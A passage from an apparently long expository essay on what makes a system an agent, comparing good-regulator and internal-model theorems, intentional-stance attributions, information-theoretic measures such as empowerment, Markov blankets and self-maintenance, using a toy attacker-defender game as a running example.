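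Wentworth adds a delay to show that a regulator must store the probabilities. The regulator receives evidence, keeps a summary of it, and is only later given one of many games to play. He assumes that it plays every game optimally and that its summary contains no more information than this requires. He also assumes that whenever two pieces of evidence support different probabilities, at least one game has a different best strategy for each. The summary must then distinguish two pieces of evidence exactly when they support different probabilities.

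In the changing invasion game, a defender that starts with no idea of the rule should assign the straight rule a probability of 86% after one round that fits it and 93.4% after two. If the defender only has to block, it should follow the arrow in both cases, so it doesn't need to remember which one occurred. But if someone may later offer it a bet that costs 0.9 and pays 1 if the rule is straight, it does need to remember, because it should accept after two rounds and refuse after one. If it might be offered a bet at any price, it has to store the exact probability.

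Wentworth's result gives a much better reason to speak of a model inside the system, because it concerns what the system remembers. Richens and colleagues also rely on a variety of goals, but they recover transition probabilities from an agent's policy and leave open where the agent holds that information. However, few systems meet the conditions of Wentworth's result. Over an endless game, the straight rule can give infinitely many different probabilities, so no defender with finitely many states could meet them. A defender with plenty of memory could also keep the raw record of past rounds and calculate the probability only when it needed to.

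### The internal model principle

Control theorists developed a related result, the internal model principle, which does include time. It concerns an environment that produces disturbances, a device that the disturbances affect (the "plant") and a controller that has to counteract them. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, identify four assumptions behind a general version of it:

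1. The environment runs on its own, the plant responds to both the environment and the controller, and the controller responds to the plant.
2. Wherever the whole system starts, it eventually reaches the target states and stays there.
3. From then on, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. From then on, each state of the environment occurs together with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

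Let $T$ be the rule that takes the environment from one state to the next, and $U$ the controller's own rule once the system has settled. The principle then guarantees a function $f$ from environment states to controller states such that

$$f(T(e))=U(f(e)).$$

So the controller behaves like a simplified copy of the environment that keeps pace with it.

*The Internal Model Principle*, an informal explanation of the theorem, leaves out the plant, which makes the idea easier to see. Suppose an attacker tries doors 1, 2 and 3 in turn, repeatedly. The defender has a counter with three values and goes to the door the counter shows. After a block it moves the counter on by one, and after a failure it leaves the counter unchanged. Since the attacker moves on after every round, the counter matches the attacker after at most two failures. From then on the defender blocks every attack, and the counter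 advances as if it received no percepts.

This counter is a better candidate for a model than the function $h$, because its current value determines where the attacker will be in any later round. It still isn't a world model, since it contains no information about what would happen if the defender went to another door. Its designer also built the cycle into it, and experience supplies only the attacker's current place in that cycle.

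The assumptions exclude most of the cases that matter for agency. Baltieri and colleagues call the third assumption quite strong, because a controller in a noisy environment may have to keep reacting to stay on target. They find the fourth hard to motivate, but without it one can prove only that the controller models the whole system, including itself. No defender in the changing invasion game meets even the second assumption, because the next attacker always has a chance of getting in.

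The assumptions also nearly contain the conclusion. If the controller runs on its own and each environment state occurs with one controller state, the controller can hardly fail to track the environment. When a reader of *The Internal Model Principle* objected that the theorem seems to assume what it proves, its author largely agreed, but added that the theorists' substantive claim is that the assumptions naturally hold when a real controller does its job.

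Thobani's counterexample is the suspension of a bicycle on bumpy ground. He treats the terrain as the environment, the frame as the plant and the spring as the controller, and counts regulation as perfect whenever the ground is level. The length of the spring corresponds to the height of the terrain, and it stays constant on level ground because the force on the spring doesn't change. Thobani argues that the spring meets the principle's criteria for an internal model, though nobody would say that it has one. In his view, a model must make predictions about the system it represents that the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The spring doesn't meet this standard, because it only responds to the bump already under the wheel. The defender's counter could, because the defender uses it to reach the right door in time.

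### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers every successful regulator in their setting, including those that can't see the whole state of their environment. They do this by redefining what it means to have a model. An observer attributes beliefs to the system, and the theorem gives the conditions under which the attribution fits.

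The agent has memory states $m$, the environment has states $e$, and both are deterministic. The observer chooses a good set $G$ of joint states $(m,e)$. The agent is a good regulator if $G$ has a nonempty subset $V$, called a *regulating set*, that the joint system cannot leave once inside. If the system starts in $V$, it therefore stays in $G$ forever.

For each memory state $m$, the observer then attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states

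$$B(m)=\{e:(m,e)\in V\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues call such beliefs possibilistic, because they specify which states are possible without giving them probabilities.

The beliefs must also change consistently. Suppose the agent acts, receives a percept and moves from $m$ to $m'$. The percept rules out any state in $B(m)$ in which the action would have produced a different percept. The attributed beliefs are consistent if $B(m')$ contains every environment state that could result from the remaining ones. $B(m')$ may also contain other states, so the agent may forget some of what it could have concluded.

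This consistency holds exactly when the system cannot leave $V$. If $(m,e)$ is in $V$, the next joint state $(m',e')$ must be in $V$ too, which by the definition of $B$ means that $e'$ is in $B(m')$. Because $V$ lies within $G$, the beliefs also always imply that the joint state is in $G$. So an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, updating them in response to its percepts, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, the joint state stays in $G$. Conversely, any agent that an observer can interpret in this way, with the actual environment as its model, is a good regulator.

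### A defender that always succeeds

The one-bit defender can always succeed if the task is easy enough. Suppose the rule never changes, moves never come out reversed, and the defender's only goal is to avoid letting in two attackers in a row. As before, it keeps its guess after a block and switches after a failure. The environment's state consists of the rule and how many attackers in a row have just got in.

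The largest regulating set contains the joint states in which the defender's guess is right and at most one attacker has just got in, and those in which the guess is wrong but the last attacker didn't get in. From a state in this set, a defender with a wrong guess fails once, switches and blocks every later attack. When the defender's bit is set to "follow the arrow", the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is in one of three states: straight signs with no recent failure, straight signs with one, or crossed signs with none.

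| Result of following the arrow | What a careful reasoner could conclude | New guess | New attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | straight, no failure | follow | straight with no failure or one, or crossed with none |
| Failure | crossed, one failure | go against | crossed with no failure or one, or straight with none |

In both rows the new belief includes what the careful reasoner could conclude, so the attribution is consistent. It also loses a lot of information. A single block proves that the signs are straight, yet the observer still attributes a belief that allows for crossed ones, because one bit can't record whether the defender has already had a block or is still acting on its first guess.

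The observer could also choose a smaller regulating set that contains only the joint states in which the guess is right. A defender set to "follow the arrow" would then be certain that the signs are straight. Both attributions fit the same defender, and nothing in its memory could show which is correct. Virgo and colleagues accept this, because on their account the observer chooses the regulating set.

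### Doorstops and detectives

The attributed model can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state and does nothing, but the theorem still applies to it. If the door is in a regulating set, the observer can attribute to the doorstop the belief that the door is in that set and will stay there. This belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects one by one, so that the attributed beliefs change with every clue. Many simple robots and organisms fall somewhere in between.

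The hard-wired defender is like the doorstop. It blocks every attack while the signs are straight, so an observer can attribute to it an unchanging belief that they are straight. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that successful systems learn, and it supports the claim that they model their environment only in a sense that includes doorstops. Conant and Ashby's theorem seemed to imply that engineers should start by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues conclude that the new theorem does not imply this.

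Noise is a further limitation. Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to probabilities, but extending it to systems with several possible next states would be straightforward. That extension would help little in the changing invasion game, where both rules remain possible after every result because the rule can flip and moves can come out reversed. The observer would have to attribute the same uncertainty about the rule to the four-state defender whether its guess was confident or tentative, although a confident guess is right far more often.

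In the theorem, the good set can concern the agent's own state, such as its body temperature, while the attributed beliefs are still about its surroundings. So anything that reliably regulates itself, as living things do, can be read as having beliefs about the world outside it. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the good set might consist of all the states in which the system still exists. The goal would then depend less on the observer's choice, though the observer would still have to decide where the system ends and its environment begins.

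### Treating a system as if it were an agent

Virgo and colleagues' theorem belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, which builds on Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*. Taking this stance means explaining what a system does by treating it as having beliefs and goals. Researchers who use this approach leave open whether a thermostat is really an agent, and study in what respects it behaves like one. The observer chooses whether to take the stance, but can attribute only beliefs and goals that fit the system's actual dynamics. For example, when the one-bit defender is set to follow the arrow, no regulating set lets an observer attribute to it the belief that the signs are crossed and an attacker has just got in, because if that were true, its next move would let in a second attacker in a row.

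*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops the approach for systems that act at random or receive unpredictable percepts. An observer who knows the system's whole policy imagines an environment for it and a signal that marks success, which the system may never receive. If the policy maximises the probability of succeeding at least once in that environment, the observer may attribute the corresponding beliefs and goal to the system.

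The beliefs that an observer attributes to a system can change without new evidence. Suppose a defender plays two rounds under the same rule, never slips, never sees the results and needs to block only once. It starts out 90% sure that the signs are straight and follows the arrow in the first round. In the second round it should go against the arrow, because its move matters only if the signs are crossed. If they are straight, it has already succeeded. An observer can therefore attribute to it in the second round the belief that the signs are crossed. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating "value-laden filtering", in which the system updates by Bayes' theorem, but also as if it had learned that it hasn't succeeded yet. They show that an observer can always attribute beliefs that change in this way to an optimal agent without cognitive limits, but not always to one with limited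 memory.

They also prove that the approach can't identify agents by their behaviour alone, because every system has at least a trivial interpretation as an agent. If the observer imagines an environment in which success is certain whatever the system does, every policy is optimal. If the policy is deterministic, the observer can also find an environment in which it is the only optimal one, by imagining that any departure from it makes success impossible. Even a stone could then be interpreted as an agent that behaves optimally, given its belief that it must lie still to succeed.

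McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an attribution would ever be useful, and they acknowledge as a limitation that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which attributions are better than others. Dennett himself held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. A measure of how productive it is could distinguish the detective from the doorstop. Such a measure would probably have to account for a system's limits, such as how much it can remember, which are facts about the system itself.

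### From behaviour to structure

On the opposing view, a condition on agency must concern the system's own structure. Some part of a defender must carry a prediction about the attacker, and the defender must use that prediction to choose its move. It isn't enough that an observer can describe the defender as predicting the attacker. Adlam and colleagues propose conditions of this kind, and Thobani does too, requiring that an agent be able to use its model.

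The best argument for this view is that structure explains things that attributed beliefs don't explain. McGregor and colleagues themselves point out that someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, although the two statements are true in exactly the same situations. Their framework can't distinguish these beliefs. To explain why a person hesitates over the second, or gets it wrong, we have to know how she stores and processes the information.

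A supporter of the as-if view can point out that descriptions of structure involve choices too, such as whether to count a system's memory as part of its input. But the two kinds of description still differ, because once we have settled what counts as a stored probability, whether a given device stores one is a question of fact. An observer who knew everything about the one-bit defender could still choose whether to attribute certainty or doubt to it.

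If agency depends on structure, we need to know when behaviour is good evidence of that structure. Researchers who study the foundations of agency call this the agent structure problem. "Agent structure" usually means something close to Adlam and colleagues' conditions: a world model, a process that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values used to choose among those actions. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II* considers what the internal model principle might contribute to the problem.

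The hope is to prove, roughly, that any policy that has a short description and does well for a long time across a varied class of environments must have a high degree of agent structure. The description must be short to exclude enormous lookup tables. The environments must be varied because simple rules can master a narrow class of them. For example, a device that always keeps to the left-hand wall will find its way out of any maze without loops. A precise conjecture would also require a definition of degrees of agent structure, which is difficult in itself.

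Success in a single environment, even combined with a short description, doesn't prove that a system contains a world model. In the changing invasion game, the four-state defender has a very short description, and a test would have to detect a difference of about one guess in a thousand to distinguish it from a defender that calculates exact probabilities. Yet the four-state defender has no world model and no process for comparing actions.

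Testing a defender on many tasks would help, since Wentworth's result shows that an optimal and economical regulator may have to store probabilities if its later tasks vary enough. But this wouldn't establish the rest of the structure. A defender that stored the exact probability of the straight rule could handle every bet with the fixed rule of accepting if the probability is higher than the price. It would hold a precise belief about its environment and use it without predicting the results of its actions.

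## Whether learning, prediction and error correction are enough

A system could learn, predict and correct its errors without influencing anything outside itself. An automatic weather station, for example, could learn from its records, predict tomorrow's rain and revise its method after bad forecasts. If its forecasts affected nothing outside the station, few people would call it an agent. So even if these three conditions are necessary for agency, they may not be sufficient.

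### A forecaster whose output reaches nothing

The changing invasion game provides an exact example of this case. If the four-state defender's chosen move is disconnected from its motor, the defender never leaves its place and every attacker gets in. It could not learn the rule from its failures, because it would fail every round, so after each round it receives a report of which way the attacker went. One report in ten is wrong. The defender compares the report with the move it chose, treating a match as it used to treat a block and a mismatch as it used to treat a failure.

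A right guess about the rule produces a match with probability 0.9 and a wrong guess produces one with probability 0.1, as with blocks. The memory therefore goes through the same states with the same probabilities as before, and the forecaster guesses the rule as well as the connected defender does. The formula for a round now has $R(r\mid e)$ in place of $R(r\mid e,a)$. Since $T$ never depended on the action in this game, none of the environment's factors now depends on it.

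A more sophisticated forecaster would still not influence anything. It could keep three copies of its memory, record how often its forecasts come true, and calculate the expected utility of actions it cannot take. These additions would give it protected memory, a simple self-model and much of what deliberation requires.

Someone who thinks the three conditions are sufficient could reply that the forecaster, which has no influence on its environment, doesn't meet them. It can't correct errors because it can't bring anything closer to a target, and if an output that affects nothing isn't an action, it can't learn to act differently either. Both replies are reasonable, but they add influence as a further condition by including it in the meanings of "correcting" and "learning".

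The replies also don't help with a learning thermostat. Suppose a thermostat learns how fast a house cools, predicts what an hour of heating will do, and corrects both the temperature and its own estimates. It meets all three conditions in every sense, and its output warms the house. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that behaviour alone can't settle whether something is an agent, using the example of an ordinary thermostat, which most people wouldn't want to call a true agent. People are probably less sure about the learning version, and those who define "agent" broadly count both versions as agents. The disconnected forecaster is a better counterexample because it has no working actuator, which even the broadest common definition (sensors, actuators and a program) requires.

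A simulated predictor can develop stable internal organisation without influencing what it predicts, so such organisation doesn't show that a system acts. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) first had a small recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from step to step, predict a noisy signal that it couldn't influence. Five dimensions described 95% of the variation in the network's 192 state variables. When Ye disturbed the state with noise, it returned almost completely to its earlier pattern.

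### Effect and choice

The obvious remedy is to require that the system's actions make a difference. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, state this in terms of information. Let $S$ be the state that the system uses to act, $A$ its action and $S'$ the state that follows. A system has agency if it meets three conditions:

- *choice*: $H(A\mid S)>0$, so the state doesn't fully determine the action;
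- *effect*: $I(A;S'\mid S)>0$, so the action carries information about what happens next beyond what the state already carries;
- *predictive asymmetry*: $H(S'\mid S,A)\neq H(S,A\mid S')$, so predicting the outcome from its causes is harder or easier than inferring the causes from the outcome.

Hafez and colleagues measured these quantities for a simulated running robot. They froze its trained policy beforehand, so it was no longer learning, and it still met their criteria for agency. Its predictive asymmetry was −0.56, compared with almost zero for a double pendulum, which has no action variable. The researchers consider learning a requirement for intelligence rather than agency, and they think intelligence also requires a system to monitor and adapt its own interaction with the world.

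The three conditions overlap much more than they seem to. The effect can be written as

$$I(A;S'\mid S)=H(A\mid S)-H(A\mid S,S'),$$

which is never more than $H(A\mid S)$, so any system with an effect in this sense also has a choice. The difference between the two uncertainties in the asymmetry condition is always $H(S')-H(S,A)$. If $S$ and $S'$ record the same variables and the process has settled into constant statistics, then $H(S')=H(S)$ and the difference is $-H(A\mid S)$, which is the amount of choice with a minus sign. The frog on its two lily pads would then have zero asymmetry as well, although it jumps at random. In a settled process, the only condition that adds anything is effect.

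For the defenders, let $S$ contain the arrow and the whole memory, and let the outcome be the door that the defender reaches. This gives the following values in bits:

| Defender | Choice | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0.531 |
| Projective simulation, weights 3 and 1 | 0.811 | 0.412 |
| Four-state defender | 0 | 0 |
| Four-state defender, disconnected | 0 | 0 |

The conditions exclude the disconnected forecaster, but they also exclude the ordinary four-state defender, which keeps out four in five attackers. The defender's memory and the arrow determine its move, so the move adds no information beyond them, whereas the coin-tosser gets the highest score.

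Leaving the memory out of $S$ would raise the four-state defender's choice to 1 bit, because someone who sees only the arrow can't tell which way the defender will go. But choice would then measure what an observer doesn't know. A computer that runs projective simulation usually draws its random numbers from a deterministic calculation, so even a defender that uses projective simulation has 0 bits of choice if $S$ includes the state of that calculation.

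The measured effect can also be zero even when the defender's move affects the outcome. Suppose $S$ is the arrow alone and the outcome is whether the attacker gets in. The four-state defender adapts equally well to both rules, so it blocks 81% of attacks when it goes left and 81% when it goes right. Its move is therefore uncorrelated with the outcome, although in any given round the other move would probably have had the opposite result.

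A better measure considers what the available moves *would* do. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses *empowerment*, the largest amount of information that a system's actions could transmit to an outcome from a given starting state:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A;Y).$$

Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including ways the system itself would never use. For any given rule and attacker, the connected defender's moves could transmit 0.531 bits to the result, while the disconnected defender's moves could transmit none. Tsiokos also warns that empowerment depends on what counts as an action. In one of his test cases, a schedule runs by itself. Modelling the schedule as the system's choice gives 1 bit of empowerment, but the correct model gives zero.

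Empowerment doesn't settle whether an agent must be able to do otherwise given its own preferences. In the T-shaped maze with the cheese and the electric shock, Wilson and colleagues calculate that the agent's empowerment is 1 bit at the start, 0 once it is trapped in an arm, and about 1.58 bits after it has seen the cue. They add that an agent that loves cheese would always have zero empowerment if we counted only what its preferences would let it do. That seems wrong, since a firm preference for cheese is no reason to deny that the agent acts.

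Potential influence is therefore a better requirement than actual choice, and it excludes the disconnected forecaster. But the forecaster would meet this requirement if an engineer connected its output to a lamp in an empty room. If the lamp works reliably, the forecaster has 1 bit of empowerment over it, which is more than the real defender has over the attacks. Ye requires a system's actions to affect its own observations, which excludes the forecaster if it can't see the lamp, but not if the lamp is in front of its sensor. The learning thermostat also meets Ye's requirement.

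### Patterns instead of fixed variables

All these measures require us to know already which variables belong to the agent. Biehl objects that the perception-action loop requires this too. The same set of variables is the agent's memory throughout every possible run of the process, so the model can't represent an agent that comes into existence, moves to a different part of the system or replaces its parts.

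Biehl illustrates the problem with the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch between black and white by a fixed rule. A *glider* is a small pattern that travels across the grid, and after a few steps it may occupy none of the cells it started in. Living things likewise keep their identity while their molecules change. A glider can also appear in one run and be absent from another. Biehl argues that a definition mustn't rule out in advance anything that some agents do, though he doesn't claim that a glider is an agent.

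He proposes to look for agents among *spatiotemporal patterns*, each of which specifies the values of some variables at some times. There are far too many of these, so he selects the patterns in which every part makes the rest more probable. For a pattern $x$ divided into parts $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one calculates

$$\log_2\frac{p(x)}{p(x_1)\cdots p(x_n)}$$

and takes the lowest value over all possible divisions. A pattern qualifies as an entity if this value is positive.

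In the changing invasion game, "straight in this round and straight in the next" has probability 0.475, and each of its two parts has probability 0.5. The log ratio of the joint probability to the product of the parts is $\log_2(0.475/0.25)$, or about 0.93 bits, so the pattern is an entity. "Straight in this round and crossed in the next" has a value of −3.3 bits, so it is not an entity. A rule that stays the same for two rounds is not an agent, and Biehl accepts that some entities, such as soap bubbles, aren't agents.

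The measure can also join the defender to its opponent, which is more troubling. The pattern "the four-state defender's guess is *straight* and the rule is straight" has a probability of about 0.443, against 0.25 if guess and rule were unrelated, so the measure assigns it about 0.83 bits. This entity lies partly in the defender and partly in the attacker. The better a defender tracks the rule, the more strongly the measure ties it to the attacker, so successful learning makes the boundary between them harder to find.

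Biehl and Polani (2017) define action for patterns of this kind in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*. An entity acts at time $t$ if a different entity could occupy the same variables in exactly the same surroundings and have a different next state. In the perception-action loop, this is possible exactly when $H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t)>0$, that is, when the environment's present state doesn't determine the agent's next one. The four-state defender meets this condition even though it never acts at random, because its next state depends on its current memory.

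The disconnected forecaster passes for the same reason. The definition requires a difference in the entity, not in its environment, so the forecaster can meet it without influencing its environment. Purely random events would also count as actions. Biehl and Polani find this counterintuitive and rely on the choice of entities, or on a requirement of goal-directedness, to exclude them. But Biehl doesn't define goal-directedness. His proposal therefore addresses the prior question of what could be an agent at all, and doesn't settle whether the forecaster, the lamp and the thermostat are agents.

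### Markov blankets

Another way to find the edge of an agent is to use *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the outside from the inside. Active inference usually divides the blanket into sensory variables, through which the world affects the agent, and active variables, through which the agent affects the world. In the invasion game, the arrow and the result would be sensory, the move would be active, the memory would be inside and the rule would be outside.

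Strictly speaking, the four-state defender has no such blanket. Its memory also records whether its guess is confident or tentative, which gives information about the rule that the latest arrow, move and result don't. Any system that remembers useful facts about hidden parts of its environment will violate the condition. A weaker version covers only one step. Given the defender's present memory, percepts and move, its next memory state must give no further information about the environment's next state. The defender meets this version, but so does the disconnected forecaster.

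In *unsupervised agent discovery*, a program uses this idea to look for agents in unlabelled data. One procedure groups variables that share a lot of information and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. In simulations with simple controllers, the procedure soon merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also treats devices that behave identically, such as solar panels in different places that respond alike to the sun, as a single agent. Variables that rarely change are easy to misclassify, which is a problem when looking for agents that learn slowly.

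Rocks pose a different problem, because they have clear boundaries that last much longer than those of most organisms. A hammer blow destroys a rock, while an injured animal acts to keep itself together, but this difference concerns self-maintenance rather than the boundary. One could also require a moderate exchange of information across the boundary, enough to exclude rocks but not so much that the system becomes noise. The forecaster would probably meet this requirement, since it receives an arrow and a report every round.

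### Persistence in the joint chain

A more recent proposal identifies an agent by the behaviour that lasts. Consider someone who keeps a strict routine, sleeps badly one night, wastes the next day and then returns to the routine. The routine seems more representative of him than the wasted day because he keeps coming back to it. To make this precise, the proposal looks for patterns $v$ in the joint chain that keep their shape from one step to the next:

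$$vP=\lambda v,$$

where $P$ is the transition table. Each step multiplies the pattern by $\lambda$, so patterns with a smaller $\lambda$ fade sooner. On this view the patterns are like competing subagents, and the one that survives is the agent's coherent identity.

For the frog, $\lambda$ is either 1 or 0.7. The pattern with $\lambda=1$ is the long-run distribution. The pattern with $\lambda=0.7$ is a difference between two distributions, so its entries add up to zero. It therefore can't be a probability distribution over the frog's states, and it is hard to see how the pattern could be a subagent.

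Every irreducible, aperiodic finite chain has exactly one surviving pattern, so having one doesn't distinguish agents either. For the one-bit defender, the chain of rule and guess has $\lambda$ values of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, and disconnecting the defender doesn't change them. The value 0.9 comes from the attacker's rule, so the longest-lasting departure from the surviving pattern is due to the environment.

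Using persistence as the criterion can even identify the wrong behaviour. The capped learner without forgetting eventually stops learning and moves at random, and this random movement is its most persistent behaviour.

Tsiokos avoids some of these problems by separating persistence from control. He gives the states of a small simulated world coarse labels and asks which label each one most often leads to after a fixed number of steps. If applying this map a second time changes nothing, the labels behave like stable objects. In his simulation, all the labels passed this test with a repair mechanism and none passed without one. He treats persistence as a condition for being an object that could act, and measures influence separately. Requiring persistence excludes patterns that dissolve at once, but it doesn't exclude the forecaster or the rock.

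### Goals

The lamp in the empty room suggests that a system's influence has to serve some goal. This requirement excludes little if an observer may attribute the goal, since an observer can always find some goal that a policy serves. A useful condition also has to restrict how the system pursues its goal.

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to plan over several steps, adapt its goals to its environment, have a lasting effect on that environment, and maintain an awareness of state between interactions. These criteria exclude the forecaster and its lamp, an ordinary thermostat, and the four-state defender, which never plans. They probably also exclude bacteria and marching locusts, which many biologists count as agents. A learning thermostat could still qualify if it planned a night's heating in advance and lowered its target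 when the house was empty.

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, understands goal-directed behaviour as delayed gratification, in which a system moves away from its goal to get closer to it later. A defender in the three-round invasion game does this when it gives up the first round to inspect the rule. The hatchling that crawls straight to the sea doesn't, at least on an open beach. The learning thermostat might do it by heating a room above its target before a very cold night.

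Watson doesn't offer this as a strict boundary. He asks whether a whole is more of an agent than its parts, and whether its competence belongs to it or to whoever designed or trained it. He compares two small neural networks that classify the same four training examples correctly but classify half of all possible inputs differently. The examples therefore don't determine how a network will respond to new cases, and he concludes that its response can depend on the history of the whole system. This helps answer the worry that a learner's behaviour belongs entirely to its trainer, but it doesn't show that the thermostat's *goal* is its own, because the owner still sets the temperature.

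### Self-maintenance

An organism's goals seem to be its own because it will die if it fails. We can make the defender's survival depend on its success too by adding a battery with three units of charge. Every attacker that gets in drains one unit, every block restores the full charge, and at zero the defender stops for good. The disconnected forecaster then lasts three rounds, with or without a lamp. A defender that tosses a coin lasts 14 rounds on average, the one-bit defender about 72 and the four-state defender about 77. What the defender has learned about the rule therefore affects how long it continues to exist.

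Tsiokos tests whether self-maintenance is possible with the *viability kernel*, the largest set of safe states within which the system can always remain. In each state in the kernel, the system must have enough charge for at least one action that has no chance of taking it outside the kernel. The defender's kernel is empty. A slip at one unit of charge could reduce the charge to zero, so that state isn't in the kernel. A slip at two units could then lead to a state outside the kernel, as could a slip at three, so those states are excluded too.

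If the defender can also rest at a charging point and gain a unit without risk, all three levels of charge are in the kernel. But a defender that never rested would still run down eventually, so the kernel shows only that the system could survive, not that it does anything to survive. The test is also too strict for living things, since every organism has some chance of dying whatever it does. A more realistic test would compare how long a system lasts with and without its own efforts.

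With such a test, a self-maintenance requirement would exclude the forecaster, the lamp, the rock and the learning thermostat, whose existence doesn't depend on the temperature of the house. It would also exclude most of the artificial systems that people call agents, including the frozen running robot and projective simulation. Honeybees are a difficult case, because a bee that stings a mammal usually dies, and its sting protects the colony rather than the bee. If the sting is an action, either an agent can act against its own survival or the colony is the agent.

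The defender with a battery meets every condition so far except the strictest ones on planning and choice, and many people would probably accept it as a simple agent. Nave would not, because someone could recharge it and start it again. To satisfy her, the charge would have to keep the memory and the motor from falling apart. A finite chain can represent this if the stored guess and the motor decay whenever the charge is low, and the defender can't start again once they are lost. Under her condition, though, practically no existing machine would be an agent, however well it learned, predicted and corrected its errors.
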